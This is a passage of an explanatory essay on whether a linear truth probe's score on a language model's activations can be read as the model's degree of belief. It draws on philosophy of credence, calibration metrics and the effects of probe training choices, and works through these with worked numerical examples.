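# Can a truth probe's score be read as a language model's degree of belief?

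## Degrees of belief, truth probes and calibration

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes in a language model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while it processes a text) and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely a statement is to be true. Researchers fit probes on statements they already know to be true or false, then use them on new ones. Much of the interest in probes arises because language models sometimes write falsehoods, and their activations might provide information that their answers don't. The score looks like a probability, but whether 0.8 means that the model is 80% sure depends first on what a degree of belief is. Philosophers had debated that question for decades before language models existed.

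### Credence

Philosophers call a degree of belief in a proposition a credence, and put it on a scale from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). If a woman's credence in rain tomorrow is 0.7, then a ticket that pays one dollar if it rains and nothing if it doesn't is worth 0.7 × 100 cents + 0.3 × 0 cents = 70 cents to her, and that is the most she should pay for it. Conversely, Ramsey (1931) proposed in *Truth and probability*, written in 1926, that the odds a person finds acceptable could be used to measure her degrees of belief.

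Betting prices are good evidence of a credence but make a poor definition of one. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives two reasons. An extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so people do not in general value bets at their average payout. Buying a bet can also change the belief it was supposed to measure. Someone who is nearly sure that she will buy no bets today should not pay 99 cents for a bet on that proposition, since the purchase makes it false. In *Precise Credences*, Titelbaum describes the view that has mostly replaced the betting definition. On this view, a credence is a mental state with many connections to behaviour and to other attitudes, including a willingness to bet.

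Three of these connections matter most. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, epistemologists study how a person's beliefs should fit together, how they should guide her decisions, and how they should change when she learns something new.

Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. If the woman's credence in rain is 0.7, her credence in no rain has to be 0.3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates incoherence with a person whose credences in a proposition and its negation are 0.75 and 0.30. If the proposition is that it will rain, this person would pay 75 cents for a ticket that pays one dollar if it rains, and 30 cents for a ticket that pays one dollar if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the person spends $1.05 to get $1 back, whether or not it rains.

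Credences and desires together also guide a person's choices. Suppose someone counts carrying an umbrella as one unit of bother and getting soaked as five. If her credence in rain is 0.7, the expected bother of going without the umbrella is 3.5 units, so she should take it. If her credence is 0.1, the expected bother is only 0.5 units, so she should leave it at home.

Suppose her 0.7 credence in rain is made up of 0.6 for a dark dawn followed by rain and 0.1 for a clear dawn followed by rain. She also gives 0.1 to a dark dawn and a dry day, and 0.2 to a clear dawn and a dry day. She wakes up and the sky is dark. Under conditionalization, the standard rule for updating on evidence, she drops the two clear-dawn possibilities to zero and scales up the other two by a common factor until they add up to 1. Her new credence in rain is 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86.

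None of this carries over easily to a language model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that we can offer a model a bet but can't really pay the model, and that it is unclear whether it would care about the money. But researchers can inspect and change every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a person, so they look there for degrees of belief.

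### From a statement to a score

A model processes "The city of Paris is in France." as a row of tokens, each a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. It turns each token into a starting vector, its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things. Its attention step moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each token separately. The layer adds the results of both steps to the vector that was already there. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector at a given token after layer $\ell$ is

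$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $a_\ell$ is the output of the attention step and $m_\ell$ the output of the neural network. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running sum the residual stream. It does no processing of its own. It is the channel through which layers pass information to one another, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

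An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) studied two models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, so even a short sentence gives a researcher hundreds of activations to choose from. Most researchers choose a token at the end of the statement, because activations at earlier tokens contain no information about the tokens that follow. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found experimental support for this choice in *The Geometry of Truth*. They ran a model on a prompt that ended with a true statement about Toronto being in Canada, and on the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto". Then they copied single activations from the true run into the false one and recorded how far the model's output shifted from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". One group of influential activations was at the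 last word of the statement and the full stop after it.

Researchers choose which layer to probe largely by trial and error. Azaria and Mitchell tried five layers, and in one of their models the 20th layer gave an average accuracy of 71%, compared with 64% for the last layer.

A linear probe turns the chosen activation $x$ into a score in two steps:

$$z = w \cdot x + b, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

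The probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total $z$ into a score $s$ between 0 and 1. For example, if an activation had only two numbers, (2, −1), and the weights were (0.9, 0.4) with no constant, the total would be 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4 and the score would be 0.80. The total is the log-odds of the score, the logarithm of $s/(1 − s)$, so each weighted number raises or lowers the log-odds of "true". The activation is the probe's only input, so the probe never receives the sentence itself.

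Training on labelled statements sets the weights by pushing scores towards 1 for true statements and towards 0 for false ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) fits a linear probe to the final token's activations on 70% of a dataset and tests it on the other 30%. It first subtracts the average activation and leaves out the constant $b$, so an activation equal to the average gets a score of exactly 0.5, whether or not the model is undecided about the statement.

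*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces probes of this general kind to work by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio in 2016. Truth probes began in December 2022 with *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, by Burns, Ye and colleagues, who used no labels. They attached both "Yes" and "No" to each question and searched for a probe whose two scores were confident and added up to about 1. Its average accuracy over ten datasets was 71.2%, against 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a linear probe trained with labels on the same activations. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, later found settings in which such label-free methods pick up some other prominent feature instead of knowledge. In April 2023 Azaria and Mitchell used 6,084 labelled true and false statements, on six topics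 such as cities, animals and chemical elements, to train and test a small neural network as a probe. They always tested it on a topic left out of its training, and it labelled 71% to 83% of statements correctly, depending on the language model. Later that year Marks and Tegmark returned to linear probes, with simpler and less ambiguous statements. In the larger models they tested, true and false statements separated along a line in activation space, called a truth direction, and probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were over 95% accurate on translations of Spanish words.

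A correctness probe resembles a truth probe, but its training labels record whether the model's own answer is right. For *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), researchers trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token of a programming task, before the model had written any code, to predict whether the code would pass its tests. The probe ranked tasks with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone (on this measure, explained below, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The probes in *No Answer Needed* (2025) also work from the question, before the model has given an answer, so there is no statement yet to be true or false. Marks and Tegmark also distinguish truth from correctness, and for their purposes "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) computes a separate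 direction for correct answers from fifty labelled examples. If a correctness probe's score of 0.8 is a credence at all, it is a credence that the model will succeed at the task, not a credence in a statement such as "Paris is in France".

### Calibration and discrimination

The best-known results for truth probes are accuracies, the share of statements whose scores fall on the right side of a cut-off, usually 0.5. Scores of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same towards accuracy, so even a very accurate probe may give scores that make no sense as probabilities. Calibration and discrimination matter more here. A probe is calibrated if its scores match how often the statements are true, so that 80% of statements with a score of 0.8 are true, for example. Discrimination is how well the scores rank true statements above false ones, whatever scale they are on.

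Here are ten statements, half of them true, with scores from four imaginary probes.

| Statements | Truth | Probe A | Probe B | Probe C | Probe D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | true | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 | false | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 6 | true | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 7, 8, 9, 10 | false | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| **Expected calibration error** | | 0 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.40 |
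| **AUROC** | | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.16 | 0.196 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Expected calibration error sorts the $n$ statements into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the fraction of true statements in each bin, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\,\bar{y}_m - \bar{s}_m\right|$$

Bin $m$ contains $n_m$ statements with average score $\bar{s}_m$, and $\bar{y}_m$ is the fraction of them that are true. In the table, each distinct score has its own bin. Probe A gives 0.8 to five statements, of which four are true, and 0.2 to five others, of which one is true, so the gap between average score and fraction true is zero in both bins. Probe B makes the same two mistakes but scores every statement 0.99 or 0.01, so both of its gaps are 0.19.

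AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. The curve plots the share of true statements scoring above the cut-off against the share of false ones, as the cut-off moves from high to low. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Five true and five false statements make 25 pairs. Under probe A, the true statement scores higher in 16 pairs, the two statements tie in 8, and the false one scores higher in 1, so the AUROC is (16 + 4) / 25 = 0.80. Probe B ranks the statements in the same order, so its AUROC is also 0.80.

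Probes C and D show that a probe can be well calibrated without distinguishing true statements from false ones, and vice versa. Probe C scores every statement at 0.5. Since half the statements are true, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores give no information about which ones are true. Probe D ranks every true statement above every false one, but it is miscalibrated. All the statements it scores at 0.6 are true, so that score is far too low.

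The Brier score is the average squared distance between the score $s_i$ of each statement and its truth value $y_i$, which is 1 for true and 0 for false:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. Probe A misses by 0.2 on eight statements and by 0.8 on two, which gives (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. Probe D misses by 0.4 on all ten, which also gives 0.16. The Brier score improves with both calibration and discrimination, so a single value does not show which of them a probe has.

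The Brier score is useful for measuring beliefs because it is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting her actual probability. If her credence is 0.7 and she reports $s$, her expected penalty is $0.7(1-s)^2 + 0.3s^2$. This is lowest at $s = 0.7$, where it is 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 0.9, it rises to 0.25. Herrmann and Levinstein describe how an experimenter can use this to elicit a person's credences by paying her one dollar minus the penalty.

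Expected calibration error is the more fragile of these measures because it depends on the bins. Probe D's error falls from 0.40 to 0 if all ten scores are put in a single bin, because the average score is 0.5 and half the statements are true. Small samples are also a problem. Even if statements scored 0.8 have exactly an 80% chance of being true, a sample of five will contain exactly four true statements only about 41% of the time.

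Anyone with some labelled statements can also repair probe D by replacing scores of 0.6 with something close to 1 and scores of 0.4 with something close to 0. (No such replacement helps probe C.) The new scores would be much better calibrated, without any change inside the language model.

### What a score of 0.8 could be

Suppose a probe returns 0.8 for "The city of Tashkent is in Uzbekistan". The number might be the model's own credence. Azaria and Mitchell lean towards this reading when they write of statements that the model "believes". If they are right, the model's credence in the negation should be 0.2, and the 0.8 should affect what the model does and change when the model gets relevant evidence.

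A probe's score might instead be an observer's estimate, the probability that an outsider who sees the activation should give to the statement. For example, someone who has kept barometer records for years may know that it rained on 80% of the days when the needle stood where it stands this morning. Her 0.8 is well calibrated and worth betting on, but it isn't the barometer's degree of belief, because barometers have no beliefs. Good calibration alone therefore cannot settle whether a probe has found a credence in the model.

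Or the 0.8 might be a bare classification score, useful only for sorting. Some uses need only that. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how models acquire factual knowledge, uses a probe of Azaria and Mitchell's type to score each of the four options in a multiple-choice question, and takes the highest-scoring option as the answer. Squaring all the scores would not change any answer, because their order would stay the same.

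An observer's estimate is enough for someone who only wants to know where Tashkent is, but predicting how the model will act when something depends on the city's location requires the model's own credence, if it has one.

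## What would make an internal number a degree of belief

Philosophers disagree about what a credence is, so they disagree about what evidence would show that a model has one. Some infer a person's credences from her choices, while others treat credences as inner states that cause those choices. A third group holds that her credences are whatever degrees of belief make the best sense of her behaviour as a whole.

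### Recovering credences from choices

Because an extra dollar isn't worth the same to everyone, Ramsey proposed measuring desires and credences together. Suppose a woman prefers coffee to water. She doesn't mind whether she gets coffee on heads and water on tails or the other way round, so her credence in heads must be 0.5. She would be just as happy with a cup of tea as with either gamble, which puts tea halfway between water and coffee. If water counts as 0 and coffee as 1, tea is 0.5. Suppose the same method puts juice halfway between tea and coffee, at 0.75. She is then offered coffee if it rains tomorrow and water if it doesn't. If she would just as happily take juice for certain, her credence in rain is 0.75, since that is the only credence at which the gamble is worth as much to her as the juice.

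This only works if coffee is worth as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one, and if she doesn't care about heads for its own sake. Ramsey called propositions like "the coin lands heads" ethically neutral, and Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* develops a version of the method that doesn't require them.

A representation theorem gives conditions under which someone's preferences determine her credences. In Savage's version, which Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, summarise, an act is a function that assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. If a person's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, there are a credence function $P$ and a utility function $u$ such that she prefers act $f$ to act $g$ exactly when

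$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)) > \sum_s P(s)\,u(g(s))$$

One axiom is transitivity: if she prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, she prefers coffee to water. Another is the sure-thing principle, which says that if two acts have the same outcome when it rains, her preference between them can't depend on what that outcome is. The theorem guarantees that there is only one such $P$, and only one $u$ apart from the choice of zero and unit. But this uniqueness assumes that she maximises expected utility, and a different decision rule could fit the same choices with different numbers.

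Ramsey later moved further from psychology. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, he treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

A researcher can apply such a theorem only to an agent with preferences over a very wide range of acts, and those preferences must stay the same while she measures them. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that language models meet these conditions. They are unsure whether models have preferences at all, and in 2024 they also thought models showed too little behaviour to work with, since a model only outputs probabilities for tokens and doesn't make long-term plans. The objection about behaviour is weaker now that models carry out long tasks with software tools. The doubt about preferences is harder to answer. If a model's choice between two gambles changes with the wording of the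 offer, its choices violate the axioms and the theorem gives no credence function.

### Inner causes and best interpretations

On the mentalist account, a credence is a real psychological state that, together with a person's desires, causes behaviour. The person's choices are evidence of the credence but don't constitute it. Keeling and Street think that researchers who attribute confidence to language models must have this account in mind, because their evidence is a model's answers and its reports of its own confidence rather than a consistent pattern of choices, and they expect the result to show something about how the model works. The account doesn't require neurons. If a state is a credence because of what it does, a pattern of activations could be one.

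The model's credence in this sense could be the feature of the activation that the probe detects. It cannot be the probe's score, because researchers compute the score outside the model and nothing the model does depends on it. At best, the score measures that feature, as a thermometer reading measures temperature.

Donald Davidson and David Lewis held versions of what Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call interpretationism. On this view, a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour, and what is inside it isn't directly relevant. Different combinations of belief and desire can explain the same behaviour. A man carrying an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want shade. An interpreter therefore needs some further assumption to choose between them. Davidson assumed that the other person's beliefs are mostly true. Lewis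 preferred to attribute the errors that we would have made with the same evidence and training.

Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world. In one of their examples, researchers trained a model only on lists of Othello moves, and probes on its activations could classify each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. But Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have beliefs and desires, which would require outputs stable enough to be best explained as the pursuit of goals. The way models play games suggests that they may meet this requirement, but doesn't settle the question. An interpretationist would therefore not accept even a perfect truth probe as proof of belief.

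### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein draw on all these traditions but start from the model's internals. They look for a mechanism by which the model tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and uses the tag to generate text. They propose four standards for such a representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more sense it makes to call it belief-like.

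Yes-or-no beliefs are accurate if most of them are true, at least on subjects that the model should know about. Credences must be accurate by a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, so it isn't enough for scores to fall on the right side of 0.5. Herrmann and Levinstein also suggest including claims that no model could know, such as that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, for which a sensible credence is about 0.5.

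They chose accuracy over reasonableness because it is easier to check and because true beliefs would help explain why models succeed at their tasks. The drawback is that a model trained on misleading data could have reasonable credences and still fail the accuracy requirement.

Accuracy isn't enough to make a probe's score a degree of belief, because researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, where the probe could be detecting a property that correlates with truth, such as being easy to verify online. For example, the statements Azaria and Mitchell used for their probes contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences.

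Coherence requires yes-or-no beliefs to be logically consistent and credences to obey the laws of probability. If a model's credence is 0.9 that Paris is in France and 0.8 that Proust was a French author, its credence that both are true can't exceed 0.8, because a conjunction can't be more likely than either of its parts. It also can't be below 0.7, because the chances that each part is false add up to only 0.3. The measurement method therefore has to work on compound sentences too. It should also give the same number for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup".

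Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars is even, but a model's credences that it is even and that it is odd should still add up to 1. Because this test doesn't depend on the answers, coherence alone can't identify beliefs. A probe that gave 1 to everything true in the world of a novel and 0 to everything false in it would be coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein think this is why the method of Burns and colleagues, which searches for coherent scores, proved fragile.

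A representation is uniform if the same method of decoding works for the locations of cities, the sizes of numbers and every other subject. For yes-or-no beliefs, it would be enough for one boundary to separate true statements from false ones in every subject, with the true ones always on the same side. For degrees of belief, a given score must also stand for the same strength of belief in every subject. If statements about cities that score 0.8 are true 80% of the time, but statements about numbers with that score are true 95% of the time, the score may stand for different strengths of belief in the two subjects.

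Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. A model that tracked truth differently in each subject would in some sense have beliefs, but researchers couldn't identify them in new subjects. They see weak evidence against uniformity in Marks and Tegmark's finding that the truth direction differs between positively and negatively phrased statements about cities. Uniformity proves little unless the other standards are also met, since a probe for sentence length could also work in every subject.

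Use requires the model to rely on the representation as it would on a belief when it produces its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. Researchers then push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it uses the representation.

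A credence should also have effects that depend on its size and on the stakes. Someone who minds a soaking five times as much as carrying an umbrella should take the umbrella when her credence in rain is above 0.2. Lowering that credence from 0.7 to 0.4 should therefore not change her decision, but lowering it to 0.1 should make her leave the umbrella at home.

Use is the hardest standard to test, because what a model does with a belief depends on its other internal states. For example, an honest speaker and a liar can both rely on the same true belief but say different things. Desires also drive behaviour, so an internal state that affects behaviour isn't necessarily a belief. Still, use is the standard that best distinguishes a model's credence from an observer's estimate, which could be accurate, coherent and uniform even if the model never used the information behind it.

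### Whether models have credences and whether anyone can measure them

Keeling and Street defend three claims about the confidence that researchers attribute to models. The first is that researchers mean these attributions literally. When they describe a model's confidence that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, they can't just mean the probability of the next token, because the proposition is about a film, not about which token comes next. Many also seem to mean more than a useful, well-calibrated number they can extract, since they say they want honest models, and some warn that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. That warning only makes sense if extracting good probabilities from a model differs from measuring its credences.

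Their second claim is that models may well have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. They don't rely on models' own reports of confidence, since training teaches models to imitate people who make such reports. A better argument is that credences might explain what models can do. For example, a model can navigate a simulated environment with text commands and then describe its layout, perhaps because it has degrees of confidence about where things are. But it might only have learned statistical patterns in language that are good enough for the task.

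Keeling and Street accept that truth probes show that activations contain information about truth, but they give two reasons why this is not enough to establish credence. First, a probe would also succeed if the model had desires about the statements and the strength of those desires correlated with truth. Second, even a belief-like representation might not be graded. A model that sorts statements into "true", "false" and "no idea" could still give a probe high accuracy, and even a good AUROC.

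Their third claim is that even if models have credences, the usual measurements may not track them. When a model reports "95%", it might have produced a different number, because software picks each token at random from the model's output probabilities. Asking the same question a hundred times and counting the answers helps, but the count depends on settings the user chooses, such as temperature, which controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. Suppose "Yes" and "No" are the only serious candidates, and "Yes" scores 1 higher on the model's internal scale. At a temperature of 1, "Yes" gets a probability of 73%, and at 0.5 it gets 88%. The model's credence presumably doesn't change when the user changes the temperature. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, but they still see no positive reason to think that the frequencies reveal credences.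 Reading credences directly from token probabilities raises a different problem, since those are probabilities of words, not propositions.

They don't extend this third argument to probes. A probe on the last token of a statement avoids the problem with temperature, because the activation is the same at every temperature setting. But their doubts about what kind of state the probe detects still apply.

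### Credences as beliefs about probability

So far, a credence of 0.8 in rain has meant an attitude of a certain strength towards the proposition that it will rain. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, hold instead that belief has no degrees, and that a high credence in rain is an ordinary belief that rain is likely.

The relevant probability is evidential probability, which is how strongly a body of evidence supports a proposition. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether the next toss will use a two-headed or a two-tailed coin. Once that coin has landed, the objective chance that the next toss lands heads is 0 or 1, but the evidential probability is ½ for anyone who hasn't seen the result. Buchanan and Dogramaci add that a belief about this probability isn't about any particular person's evidence, and that whoever assesses it should use her own evidence.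 Two people with different evidence can therefore disagree about whether rain is likely, instead of each describing a separate body of evidence.

One argument for the view comes from assertion. A forecaster who says that rain is very likely doesn't assert anything more strongly than one who says it is unlikely. They assert different probabilities, and people can believe exactly what a forecaster asserts. The view also simply explains why credences should be coherent. It is irrational to be more confident that it will rain than that it will rain or snow because the two beliefs can't both be true. The chance of rain can't be higher than the chance of rain or snow.

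In *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, Lennertz (2025) discusses a case that causes trouble for the view that they are. A mathematician tells Amy that her package has arrived if and only if a certain mathematical claim is true. Amy's evidence settles whether the package has arrived, but she can't work out the mathematics. Her credence that it has arrived is 0.5, yet she knows that the evidential probability is either 0 or 1. Lennertz replies that Amy accepts a probability of 50% when deciding what to do, without believing it, much as an engineer might use Newton's laws without thinking them strictly true. A language model can easily be in Amy's position, since a prompt may contain everything needed to answer an arithmetic question that the model hasn't worked out.

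Schwarz, in *Are credences beliefs about probability?*, thinks the view fails for a more general reason. Even if people's credences ought to match the evidential probabilities, that norm isn't part of what "credence" means. We can imagine someone who bets heavily on a proposition and says she is confident of it, while judging that the evidence is against it. If a credence were a belief about evidential probability, her state of mind would be unintelligible.

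Schwarz accepts a weaker version, on which "she has credence 0.8 in rain" can be translated as "she believes that the probability of rain is 0.8", with no mention of evidence. But the translation also works in reverse. Believing that the probability of rain is 0.8 isn't an ordinary belief about how the world is, and perhaps we can only understand it as a credence of 0.8. He also points out that the scale from 0 to 1 is a convention. He finds it attractive to think that credences instead measure comparative confidence, which is being more confident of one thing than of another. On that account, a model could have credences without storing any number between 0 and 1, as long as it ranked propositions by confidence in a sufficiently regular way.

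The dispute affects where researchers should look for a degree of belief. A truth probe run on "Tashkent is in Uzbekistan" is suited to finding a graded tag on that statement. If Buchanan and Dogramaci are right, a model with a credence of 0.8 would instead represent something like "Tashkent is probably in Uzbekistan" and treat it as true. Researchers could then run the probe on statements that put the probability at 10%, 20% and so on, and see whether the score peaks near 80%.

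### Tests of a score

On the preference account, a researcher would start with the model's choices rather than the probe. She could offer the model a game in which it either names Tashkent's country or stays silent. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses two, and silence earns nothing. If the model prefers more points to fewer and its credence in Uzbekistan is 0.8, the expected value of answering is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points, so it should answer. If a wrong answer loses nine points, the expected value is 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so it should stay silent. If the model's choices across many such games were consistent enough, she could work out a credence from them and compare it with the probe's score.

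A mentalist would also want to change the activation. If an edit lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.6, the model should stop answering when a mistake loses two points, but continue when it loses one. Researchers would have to repeat this in tasks that call for different words, because an edit that only made the word "Uzbekistan" less likely could have the same effect in a single game. An interpretationist would test whether a credence of 0.8 and one stable set of goals predict the model's behaviour across all these tasks better than other combinations of credence and goals do.

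The four standards apply to a model at a single moment, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how its credences should change over time. They hesitate to set any rule for changes during training, but think it may be reasonable to expect some consistency within a conversation. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the philosopher Grace Helton goes further and argues that a state that can't change in response to strong contrary evidence isn't a belief. Conditionalization determines exactly how much a credence should change in response to evidence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 that Tashkent is in Uzbekistan, and the prompt adds a report that it is, from a source that is twice as likely to say so if it is true as if it is false. The report should double the odds from 4:1 to 8:1, which raises the credence to about 0.89.

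## What training makes a probe's score mean, and whose probability it is

Tests that use choices, edits and new evidence all compare a probe's score with what the model does. The score also gets a meaning from the probe's training. Researchers choose a penalty, and training adjusts the probe's weights to minimize it, so the penalty determines which quantity the score estimates.

### Log loss and the training mix

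Most researchers who have labels fit a linear truth probe by logistic regression. They look for the weights with the lowest average log loss on the training statements. For a statement with score $s$ and truth value $y$ (1 for true, 0 for false), the log loss is

$$-y\ln s-(1-y)\ln(1-s)$$

If a probe gives a statement a score of 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 when the statement is true and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 when it is false.

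Suppose many training statements share the same activation $x$, and a fraction $p$ of them are true. The activation is the probe's only input, so all of these statements get the same score. Their average loss, and its slope, are

$$L(s)=-p\ln s-(1-p)\ln(1-s),\qquad \frac{dL}{ds}=-\frac{p}{s}+\frac{1-p}{1-s}$$

The slope is zero only at $s=p$, where the loss is lowest. If eight in ten of the statements are true, a score of 0.8 gives an average loss of 0.500, while 0.7 gives 0.526 and 0.9 gives 0.545. Log loss is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, and training pushes the score towards P(true | $x$), the share of true statements among training statements with that activation.

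Real statements almost never share an activation exactly, and a linear probe can't give every activation its own score, because its log-odds have to change at a constant rate along each direction. Marks and Tegmark analyse a case where this restriction does no harm. The activations of true statements form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud around a point $\theta$, those of false statements form a cloud of the same shape around $-\theta$, and half the statements are true. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes the shape of the clouds, then

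$$\ln\frac{P(\text{true}\mid x)}{P(\text{false}\mid x)}=2\,\theta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x$$

The right-hand side is linear in $x$, so a linear probe can match it exactly. If each activation were a single number, with the clouds centred on 1 and −1, each with variance 2, the log-odds would be $x$. An activation of 1.39 would then score 0.80, because true statements would be four times as common there as false ones.

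When the clouds have other shapes, the score is only the best approximation a linear probe can give. Even then, if the probe has an unpenalized constant term, minimizing log loss makes the average score on the training statements equal the share of them that are true.

Strictly, the score estimates how a statement is labelled. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that this matches the truth only if every label is right. If a random 5% of the labels were wrong, the ideal score for an obvious truth would be 0.95, however sure the model was. Two labels also can't mark a statement as neither true nor false, so a three-class probe called sAwMIL adds a third label for such statements.

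### Moving the score without changing the model

By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that the probe estimates are a sum of two terms:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{true}\mid x)}{P(\text{false}\mid x)}=\ln\frac{f(x\mid\text{true})}{f(x\mid\text{false})}+\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The densities $f$ describe how common the activation is among true statements and among false ones, and $\pi$ is the share of training statements that are true. When that share is 50%, the last term is zero. If a researcher raises it to 80%, the last term becomes ln 4 = 1.39, and every statement's log-odds rise by that amount. The score for an activation that is equally common among true and false statements rises from 0.5 to 0.8, while a score of 0.8 becomes 0.94 and a score of 0.2 becomes 0.5. The language model and the order of the statements stay the same.

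In most truth-probe datasets, half the statements are true because researchers chose that share. Marks and Tegmark wrote one true and one false statement for each city, and removed surplus true statements from an existing dataset. For sentences of the form "both A and B", they made each part true with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$ (about 71%), so that the whole sentence would be true half the time. Burns and colleagues also balanced their labels. Balancing is a sensible way to compare probes, but it means that a score of 0.8 is right only for a collection in which half the statements are true. Among the options of a four-way multiple-choice test, a quarter are true, and the same activation should score 0.57.

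Marks and Tegmark subtract the average activation and leave out the constant, which makes the balance of true and false statements matter even more. Suppose 80% of the statements in the one-number example above were true. The average activation would be 0.6, and this kind of probe would give that activation a score of 0.5, although 88% of the statements with it would be true.

The strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights, can also change the scores. It matters most when a probe can separate the true training statements from the false ones perfectly, which is often easy. With 4,096 weights and a constant, a linear probe can separate up to 4,097 statements for almost any set of activations, even if the labels are random. Marks and Tegmark's dataset of negated Spanish translations has only 354 statements.

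When every score is already on the correct side of 0.5, log loss has no minimum. Doubling all the weights moves every score closer to 0 or 1 and lowers the loss, and doubling them again lowers it further. The weights therefore grow without limit during training, and the scores approach 0 or 1. The boundary between true and false still converges. As Marks and Tegmark note, logistic regression approaches the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest statements on either side.

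Researchers usually prevent this by adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the loss, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $\lVert w\rVert$ is the length of the weight vector. Suppose there are two training statements, a true one with activation 1 and a false one with activation −1. Minimising $\ln(1+e^{-w})+\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ gives the following results.

| Penalty strength λ | Weight | Score of the true statement | Score of the false statement |
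|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.14 | 1.41 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.002 | 4.66 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0 | grows without limit | approaches 1 | approaches 0 |

These probes all have 100% accuracy and an AUROC of 1. Whether the score is 0.6 or 0.99 depends only on a setting the researcher picked.

Some ways of picking the penalty strength are less arbitrary than others. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted probes with a broad range of penalty strengths and kept the one that performed best on held-out data. If "best" means highest accuracy or AUROC, this procedure can't choose between the rows of the table. If it means lowest log loss, and the probe makes some mistakes on the held-out data, the procedure favours scores that match the frequency of true statements there. The scale then has a meaning, but it is again P(true | $x$).

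The kind of probe also affects how well its scores are calibrated. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained logistic regression and small neural networks on the same 600 examples in each domain to predict whether a model's answers were correct. The neural networks had substantially higher calibration error in every domain, which the paper attributes to overfitting.

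### The difference-of-means probe

Marks and Tegmark also use a probe that involves no loss at all. They average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

$$\theta_{\text{mm}}=\mu^{+}-\mu^{-},\qquad s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta_{\text{mm}}\cdot x}}$$

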